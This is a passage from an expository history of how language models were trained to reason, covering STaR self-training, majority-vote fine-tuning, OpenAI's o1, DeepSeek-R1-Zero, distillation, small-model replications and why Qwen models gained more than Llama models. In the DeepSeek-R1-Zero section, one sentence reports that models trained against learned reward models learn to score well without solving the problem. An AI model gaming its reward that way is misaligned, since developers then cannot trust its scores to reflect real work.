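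Because users can switch this mode off, researchers can compare the same model with and without written reasoning. For some tasks, the benefit still depends on model size. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tested how well models match English sentences to logical formulas. Thinking made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and sometimes lowered its score slightly, but added up to 6 points for a 30-billion-parameter version. The newer Qwen3.5 models show a similar pattern in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026). Thinking lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 58.6 to 54.0, but raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 49.0 to 51.0 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 53.4 to 67.0.

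On school mathematics, step-by-step prompting is useful for smaller models too. *StyleBench* (2025) compared several styles of written reasoning in 15 models, the smallest with 270 million parameters. An ordinary chain of thought was the most consistent style for structured maths problems at every size, while styles that explore several lines of reasoning helped only models above 15 billion parameters. Because the study compared styles with each other, it does not establish that the very smallest models do better with steps than without.

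Models can be much smaller still if the task is simple enough. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes networks of about one million parameters that learned a primitive form of step-by-step reasoning on an artificial task. They are far too small to reason in ordinary language, but the task required no ordinary language.

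## 2022–2024: models trained on their own correct solutions

Prompting and voting draw on what a base model can already do, without changing the model. In 2022 researchers also began to fine-tune language models on their own chains of thought that had led to correct answers. STaR, the self-training example described earlier, was an early and influential version of this method.

### The STaR loop

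Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, an openly available base model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, they prompted the model with a few worked examples, usually ten, and it wrote one solution to each training problem. The correct solutions went into the training set for the next round's model.

The basic loop stops improving once the model solves no new training problems, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization, which uses the problems the model failed. They put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model to try again. If the new solution reached the answer, they kept it and deleted the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why a shopper would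 put grapes there.

### Why this is a form of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on correct solutions is close to a policy gradient method, the family of reinforcement learning methods to which GRPO belongs. Let π(s) be the probability that the model writes solution s to a given problem, and let R(s) be 1 if s reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the sum of π(s)R(s) over all possible solutions. To raise it, training follows its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters increase it fastest. Since the gradient of log π(s) equals the gradient of π(s) divided by π(s), we can write:

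gradient of the success rate = average over sampled solutions of R(s) × gradient of log π(s)

Fine-tuning on a solution also raises its log-probability, so fine-tuning on the correct solutions pushes the model in roughly this direction. STaR only approximates the formula because it uses one solution per problem, generated by always taking the most probable next token, and makes many updates before collecting new solutions.

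Wrong solutions have R(s) = 0, so they drop out of this formula, whereas GRPO gives them negative weights. Self-training also keeps training on problems the model has already mastered, while GRPO produces no update for them.

### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues first had GPT-J add numbers of one to five digits, writing out each column and carry. It began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, it generally did poorly at one length until it did well at the length below. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of the sums overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without written steps. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of 9 and 10 digits,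 lengths it had never practised.

They also tested GPT-J on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. Its explanations also seem to have improved. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the explanation it wrote after training higher.

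On GSM8K the score tripled but remained low. Hints contributed solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. This is probably because knowing the answer to a maths problem doesn't reveal which calculations lead to it, whereas it is fairly easy to argue for a given multiple-choice option.

### Where the loop could not start

Because STaR's first round requires above-chance accuracy, Zelikman and colleagues inferred that the model must be big enough to have some reasoning ability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could not begin improving through STaR, even on addition. GPT-J could, although its initial accuracy on two-digit sums was below 1%. The success rate needed on harder problems can therefore be very low when easier ones are also available. GPT-J is larger than GPT-2 but was also trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the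 effects of size and data.

Lucky guesses caused a different problem on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing gets 20% of answers right, and simple tricks such as picking the option most similar to the question get about 30%. GPT-J started at 36.6%, so many of the explanations in its first training set may have contained no valid reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues called filtering out bad reasoning on easily guessed questions an open problem.

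They also tried sampling more varied solutions instead of giving hints, but this made the model worse. More solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps became meaningless. Later researchers mostly chose sampling over hints. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found in preliminary tests that hints greatly increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so they sampled many solutions instead. They used Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models, which may have reached correct answers through valid reasoning more often.

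Some later work still used hints. *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning* (2024) describes giving a model a right or wrong answer and asking it to explain that answer. The good and bad explanations then provided the preferences for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

### Training without an answer key

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues replaced STaR's answer key with a majority vote. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the solutions that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Its GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with one solution per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with voting. Much of the gain came from training on the written reasoning, since training on the final answers alone raised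 the single-solution score to only 61.6%.

The method did much less for UL2, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters. Its GSM8K score rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, or from 6.4% to 7.9% with voting. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the quality of the votes may explain part of it more directly. If UL2's votes were about as accurate on the training questions as on the test, more than nine in ten of the answers it learned from were wrong. Vote quality can't explain the whole difference, because UL2 also gained little on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where most of its votes were right. Training raised its voting accuracy there from 54.0% to 55.2%, while PaLM's rose from 90.0% to 94.4%.

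Small models could learn from good solutions supplied to them, but they lacked the ability to produce such solutions themselves. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on the largest version's solutions, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K and the 62-billion-parameter model from 29.7% to 57.4%. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar difficulty with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model performed so poorly on the chosen tasks that the researchers had to fine-tune it on step-by-step solutions before applying a version of Huang and colleagues' method, even though this version could use the correct answers.

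### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can improve without an answer key only if it is better at recognising good solutions than at writing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by having base models write 128 solutions to each question and then judge their own solutions. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the solutions the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its solutions.

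Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a question are correct, but 70% of the solutions it approves are correct. The gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is this difference divided by the 40 points of possible improvement, or 25%. A better model, with 90% of all its solutions correct and 92.5% of those it approves, has the same relative gap, although its absolute gap is only 2.5 points.

Song and colleagues found that the smallest models had no gap or a negative one on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, under nearly every way of asking for a judgement. These models included half-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all of which solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute (the number of calculations used in pretraining), at least when the model had to reason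 before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Models with more pretraining could filter out a larger share of their errors, but they also made fewer errors, so the gain in percentage points did not have to grow.

This threshold applies when models judge their own solutions. With an answer key, a model can fill a training set even if only one in a hundred of its solutions is correct. In Song and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not usefully filter its own solutions, but two other teams improved models of the same family and size on GSM8K by checking final answers.

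### Did better starting models gain more?

One of these teams, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), studied a single round of self-training in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on the human solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions per training question. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the base model on the remaining solutions and the human ones.

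| Model | Worked examples in prompt | Human solutions | Own solutions added | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0% | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8% | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6% | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that better models gain less, but in the table the gain from a model's own solutions stays near 6 points for the first three models, dips to 4.8 for the fourth and disappears only for the largest. That model got almost 89 of its 100 attempts per training question right, but most of the correct solutions used the same equations, apparently because it had memorised the human solutions. Training it on a more varied set pooled from all five models, with more than 13 distinct solutions per question, did raise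 its score, to 57.9%.

Yuan and colleagues found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, tracked mathematical performance better than the number of parameters did. The two 7-billion-parameter models, for example, differed by almost 6 points after the same fine-tuning, and Llama 2 had trained for longer.

Singh and colleagues reported the opposite trend. Their method, ReST-EM, resembles STaR without hints, but the model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The smaller PaLM 2 model gained 5.9 points on MATH and 5.6 on APPS, while the larger one gained 6.3 and 6.4. The larger model also started from a higher score, where further improvement is usually harder.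 But the 0.4-point difference between their gains on MATH amounts to about 20 of 5,000 test problems, which chance could easily produce, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

The difficulty of the training problems helps reconcile the two studies. GSM8K had become easy for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, particularly after it had been trained on human solutions to the same questions, while MATH left more to learn. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, with smaller gains on easier and harder ones.

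In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) found that which of two Llama 2 models gained more from repeated self-training depended on where training began. The smaller model gained more when both were first fine-tuned on human solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 41% to 48% on GSM8K, and the 13-billion-parameter model from 48% to 53%. The larger model gained more when they began with only two worked examples in the prompt, rising from 3% to 40% while the smaller rose from 5% to 31%.

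In the second case, the larger model did better even though its ordinary accuracy (pass@1) was slightly lower at the start. Its starting pass@96 was higher, at 27% against 22%. Havrilla and colleagues likewise observed that larger models produced more varied solutions and that models with more varied solutions improved more.

### Why the gains levelled off

These loops brought little further improvement after a few rounds. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, performance levelled off after two rounds of self-training when the model had first been trained on human solutions, and after four or five when it had not. With ReST-EM, rounds after the first brought only small improvements on MATH, and the second round made the model worse on APPS.

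One reason is that the hardest problems never entered the training set. By the end of STaR's training on GSM8K without hints, GPT-J was learning from solutions to only a quarter of the problems.

On the problems that did enter the training set, the models mostly repeated solutions they had already found. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of attempts per question from 25 to 100, the smallest LLaMA's distinct solutions per question rose only from 2.9 to 5.3, and none of the extra solutions added a new question. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round while test accuracy stalled, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems. More rounds still worked better than collecting more solutions at the start. Three rounds brought the larger PaLM 2 to 41.9% on MATH, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times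 as many solutions.

Song and colleagues found that the variety of solutions also fell during training, and that the generation-verification gap shrank to nearly zero within a few rounds. The gap shrank at the same rate regardless of the model's capacity, so a better base model did not keep improving for more rounds.

Havrilla and colleagues compared self-training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a second network, which GRPO later removed. The two methods gave similar results on GSM8K, and extra rewards for good intermediate steps did not raise the final scores. PPO reached its best results after about 30,000 to 60,000 attempts. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond what they had already learned from pretraining and fine-tuning. In support, they noted that the 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@96 of 76% after brief fine-tuning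 on human solutions and about 80% after reinforcement learning.

Their results without human solutions fit this conclusion less well, since the 13-billion-parameter model's pass@96 rose from 27% to 83%. Part of that rise may come from an ability the model already had but rarely showed, because base models given a short prompt often produce unusable text. Singh and colleagues also found that ReST-EM improved the larger PaLM 2 model at every number of attempts they tested, although the gain was usually largest for a single attempt.

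Discarding every failure may also have wasted information. The practice remains common, and in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) criticise it for leaving out how reasoning goes wrong. They build training examples that contain a stronger model's wrong attempt, then a prompt to reflect, then a correct solution. This worked better than training on correct solutions alone, particularly on hard problems.

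### Two years without a leap

Zelikman and colleagues published STaR in March 2022, about two and a half years before OpenAI released o1. So the central idea of rewarding a model's own successful chains of thought was public long before it produced a large gain in ability. As late as March 2024, the best model that Havrilla and colleagues trained solved 53% of GSM8K problems, less than the largest PaLM had solved in 2022 with eight worked examples and no extra training.

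Better base models may explain the delay between STaR and the later success, but the early experiments were also small. Yuan and colleagues estimated that their whole procedure took about one ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining, and the DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier involved roughly 90 times as many attempts as Havrilla and colleagues' longer PPO runs. Nobody in this period published a training run on that scale with a weak base model, so we can't tell from the delay how much of the later progress came from better pretraining.

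## 2024–2025: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the attempts to repeat them on smaller models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

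| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, which left it far below o1's. But GPT-4o may have solved many more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, since voting misses a correct answer that isn't the most common one.

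OpenAI also reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with more compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at test time. It plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute.

### What is known about o1's origins

OpenAI did not name o1's starting model or algorithm, or say how many training problems or attempts it used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted the lack of detail soon after the release and reported that observers thought the training had included step-by-step examples produced by people. If they were right, some of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning.

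GPT-4o is an obvious candidate for the starting model because OpenAI used it as the comparison throughout, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the announcement. We therefore can't use the table to measure how much reinforcement learning added to a known base model.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that o1 followed years of research, much of which had not worked out. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at maths, partly with systems built for that purpose. He became convinced when a model trained with the new method outscored all of those systems and, when it got stuck, wrote that it had gone wrong and should step back. He had doubted that a model trained to predict the next token would ever do this.

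An earlier OpenAI project may have had the same aim. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space mentioned a rumour that Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, worked in 2021 on a project codenamed GPT-Zero, which explored giving language models more computation when they answer. Brown, their guest, did not confirm the name, but he said that Sutskever and others had been working on reinforcement learning by then, with some success. When a host asked why that attempt had failed, Brown disagreed that it had and said that the later work built on it. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a weak base model held the project back.

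### Noam Brown's claim and the dating to 2024

In the same interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, from June 2025, Brown made the much-quoted argument that pretrained models need a certain level of capability before they really benefit from extra thinking. He said this partly explains why reasoning models appeared when they did. He thought they could have come earlier, but that the same approach would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2. He compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess, which would not help even after a thousand years.

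Brown added that he had not made the measurements needed to define the effect clearly. As evidence, he mentioned that chain-of-thought prompting had failed on very small models and later helped larger ones. That matches the results of 2022, but a model can benefit from training even when prompting doesn't help it, as the smaller GPT-3 models did on GSM8K. Brown's claim therefore rules out a model like GPT-2 but doesn't settle the question for many later models.

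In their written notes, the hosts go further and suggest that OpenAI could not have moved directly from GPT-3 to o1 and needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first. They call this hypothesis "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it by leaving out the stronger models and giving GPT-3 the same training as o1.

Brown's dates count against part of the hosts' version. He said that in October or November 2023 he saw conclusive signs that the approach worked, about half a year before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Unless an unreleased version was already in use, GPT-4o can't have been necessary for the discovery, although it may have made the finished o1 much better. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, early enough to have been necessary, but the dates don't show that it was.

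Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open reasoning model Olmo 3, puts the threshold later, at about 2024. He gives this date in *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his RLHF Book, and attributes it to several sources. In *Lecture 5* of the accompanying course, he calls the required level a "capability floor". He doesn't name the sources in either place, so his date may rest on statements such as Brown's rather than on separate evidence. The date also describes when the method began to work for leading developers, which isn't necessarily when it could first have worked.

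### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning models in January 2025 and described their training in far more detail than OpenAI had. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most informative of these models for this question, as it went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning in between.

Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts of which only a few process each token, so it uses 37 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no instructions about how to reason.

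The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to score well without solving the problem.

Each training step used 32 questions, with the 16 attempts per question described earlier. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and solution length jumped.

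According to the revised report, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run, and a vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites the single-answer score from the report's earlier version, 71.0%.

The starting score of 15.6% is far above the level at which successes are too rare to learn from. If every training problem had that success rate, 93% of the groups of 16 attempts would be informative. The real share was probably lower, because a 15.6% average can include some problems the model often solves and many it never does. Even so, DeepSeek's base model could already solve some difficult competition problems.

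Another result from the same report suggests how much ability the base model already had. To make the final R1's output easier to read than R1-Zero's, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning in a conversational style. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 74.0%. The examples probably showed the model how to use what it had learned in pretraining over a longer solution, since a few thousand could hardly have taught it competition mathematics from scratch.

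### DeepSeek's failures with smaller models

DeepSeek had begun with smaller models. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* report describes early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their solutions grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason more accurately.

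DeepSeek then switched to a 32-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models with 230 and 671 billion parameters. All of these gained substantially from reinforcement learning. The company concluded that success depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and advised other researchers to use a large enough one.

This is among the most direct evidence a leading developer has given for a threshold, but it is hard to interpret because DeepSeek's short account omits the small models' starting success rates and how the company adjusted the difficulty of the training problems. AIME was the main validation test, so progress on easier problems could have gone unnoticed. The failures also came early in the project, when the training method may still have had faults.

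In the same report, DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Seven billion parameters were evidently enough for some improvement when the pretraining suited the task.

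Larger models still did better in DeepSeek's experiments. After roughly 10,000 training steps each, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47.0% and the 671-billion-parameter V3 scored 77.9%. These models also differ in pretraining data and release date, so the differences in score can't all be attributed to size.

### Distillation compared with direct training

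DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation as ways to turn the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a reasoning model. The reinforcement learning started from the base model and used problems in mathematics, programming and science, while the distillation used solutions produced with R1. The third column of scores shows QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview |
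|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 41.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME but by less than 3 on MATH, where both models were already above 90%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

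Distillation had an advantage because the distilled model learned from the results of reinforcement learning on R1, a model about 21 times its size. Distillation was cheap only because R1 had already been trained, and that training also cost money.

The distilled model's 73% on AIME shows that 32 billion parameters are enough for reasoning at that level. Yet the same pretrained model did not find such reasoning by trial and error in more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Training on R1's solutions brought even a 7-billion-parameter model to 55.5%. This suggests that these models were limited less by their number of parameters than by how rarely they produced good solutions to learn from. DeepSeek's explanation that its early failures were due to insufficient capacity therefore looks incomplete.

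### Small models that improved

Other developers soon reported better results at 7 billion parameters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the attempts to reproduce R1, lists each model's starting point, which shows whether training began from a base model or a distilled one. The table gives scores on AIME 2024.

| Model | Starting point | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 36.7% |
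| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Further training | 59.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 69.8% |

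The first two models, which share a base model, scored well below the version distilled from R1, as in DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning can still add a good deal after distillation, as much as 14 points for the Skywork models. Their scores should be considered separately from those in the first three rows, because they started from models already trained on R1's long solutions.

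MiMo-7B, from the electronics company Xiaomi, is the strongest counterexample to a size threshold. With reinforcement learning applied directly to its base model, it scored 56.4%, compared with the 47.0% DeepSeek got from a model over four times as large. Lambert notes in his lecture that Xiaomi designed the pretraining for reasoning, using 25 trillion tokens in three stages with different data mixtures. He concludes that the share of mathematics and code in the pretraining data limits how far reinforcement learning can go. The comparison supports his conclusion, but Xiaomi and DeepSeek also used different reinforcement learning recipes, which may explain some of the difference.

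Easier tasks lower the required size further. TinyZero, an inexpensive replication by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The half-billion-parameter model only guessed an answer and stopped, while models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try combinations and check them. This threshold was found within one family of models, but it is much lower than the one DeepSeek had met on AIME.

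SimpleRL-Zoo extended the comparison to ten base models from several families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and reported substantial improvements in most cases. The difficulty of the training problems was adjusted to suit the models, which may be why even weak ones solved enough problems to learn from. How much a model gained depended on its family as well as its size.

### Models with 1.5 billion parameters

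Most of the striking results at 1.5 billion parameters began with a distilled model. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that small models usually have a limited ability to explore, so they benefit particularly from imitating good solutions first. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The resulting model, STILL-3-1.5B, scored 39.33% on AIME, a relative improvement of 37%, which implies a starting score of about 28.7%.

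Such gains are hard to measure. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the improvement of 10.7 points amounts to about three more problems solved on average. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several models trained from the same distilled starting point and found no statistically significant improvement for STILL-3 or for OpenRS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Two other models improved modestly on AIME 2024, but the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which suggests that the developers had tuned their methods too closely to the older test.

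Of these models, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model of this size, but the published successes as a whole made it look more reliable than it is.

VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, scored much higher. Weibo reported 80.3% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1's 79.8%. But the company had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, so this result, too, doesn't show a small base model learning long reasoning through reinforcement learning alone.

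The largest version of GPT-2 also had 1.5 billion parameters, and in the STaR experiments GPT-2 failed to start improving even on addition. A network of the same size can now start with a useful success rate on competition problems. The main difference is the training data, which now includes solutions from much larger models. Brown may well be right about GPT-2, but its size can't be the whole reason it failed.

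### Other explanations for the timing

Better base models were one of several changes before 2024. Models could also handle more text at once, which Lambert's chapter calls a prerequisite for advanced reasoning because a single solution can take thousands of tokens. GPT-J, the model in the STaR experiments, had room for about 2,000 tokens, including the prompt. R1-Zero could write 16 times as much at the start of its training and 32 times as much at the end. However, a larger limit doesn't help a model that starts repeating itself, as DeepSeek's small models did.

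Reinforcement learning also became easier to run. It had long had a reputation for training runs that crashed or failed to learn. Lambert points to more stable methods and to free software packages such as TRL, veRL and OpenRLHF, which allowed many more researchers to use the technique. This helps explain how so many groups could repeat R1 within months. It explains less about o1, since OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning in 2022 to make language models follow instructions.

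Lambert's lecture also cites the clear reward signal from mathematics and programming. Automatic checks of final answers were already possible, though, with GSM8K and MATH, which had both existed since 2021, and STaR used answers of this kind in 2022. The scale and difficulty of the training were newer. R1-Zero trained on about 208,000 questions, more than 20 times as many as GSM8K contains. With so many questions, developers can also choose those that suit their model. According to Lambert, many developers sample about 16 solutions per problem before training and keep only problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

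He likewise says that most earlier methods differed from R1 mainly in scale, or in sacrificing general ability for better mathematics and programming. DeepSeek concluded that bringing out a model's potential requires hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. The self-training experiments of 2022 to 2024 lacked at least the computation.

A fourth possibility is that newer base models had already been trained on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. The DeepSeek report says that V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and the large amount of mathematics and code exposed it to many examples of worked reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

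Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. This denial covers deliberate copying, and R1 could still have learned indirectly from OpenAI-generated text on the web. But V3-Base probably did not read much of o1's own reasoning, because OpenAI showed users only a summary.

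DeepSeek used the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment to test this explanation. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, the month before o1, so its pretraining could not have included text from o1. Its improvement to 22.3% shows that a base model can improve through reinforcement learning without having been trained on the output of reasoning models. The experiment can't rule out the broader version of the explanation, since a specialised maths model has certainly been trained on many ordinary worked solutions. But that version is really an account of what makes base models strong, so it is compatible with the claim that the gains depend on them.

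Finally, researchers may have been working on other topics. In the Sequoia interview, Brown recalled that reinforcement learning with neural networks was fashionable from about 2015 to 2019, but when GPT-3 succeeded without it, many researchers lost faith and left the field. Even after the first signs of success, people at OpenAI disagreed about how much computing power to take from other projects. Brown told Latent Space that one colleague, who left for a competitor before o1's release, had thought OpenAI was overrating the work. The colleague reconsidered only after seeing the competitor change its research plans in response to o1.

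Brown disagreed when a host of the podcast suggested that the breakthrough might just reflect smarter base models and better data. He credited gradual progress over many experiments and OpenAI's decision to invest heavily once the results looked promising. But he also said that experiments become easier to repeat as models become faster and more capable. Progress in pretraining may therefore also have helped OpenAI develop o1 sooner by speeding up the research that led to it.

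## 2025: why Qwen models gained more than Llama models from the same training

Models of the same size can respond very differently to reinforcement learning, as the SimpleRL-Zoo comparison had suggested. In 2025 several teams looked for the reason, mostly by comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with Meta's Llama 3 models.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, the number puzzle from the TinyZero experiments. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a model can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen pulled ahead around step 30, when its solutions became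 much longer.

### Four habits of problem solving

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four behaviours in the solutions: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (starting from the target and working out what could produce it).

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size that rarely backtracked. This matters in Countdown because the first combination a model tries is usually wrong. A model that notices the failure and tries again can improve its chances of success by writing a longer solution.

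To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before starting reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved substantially and matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that showed all the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama apparently needed to see how to search before it could learn from the rewards which searches succeed.

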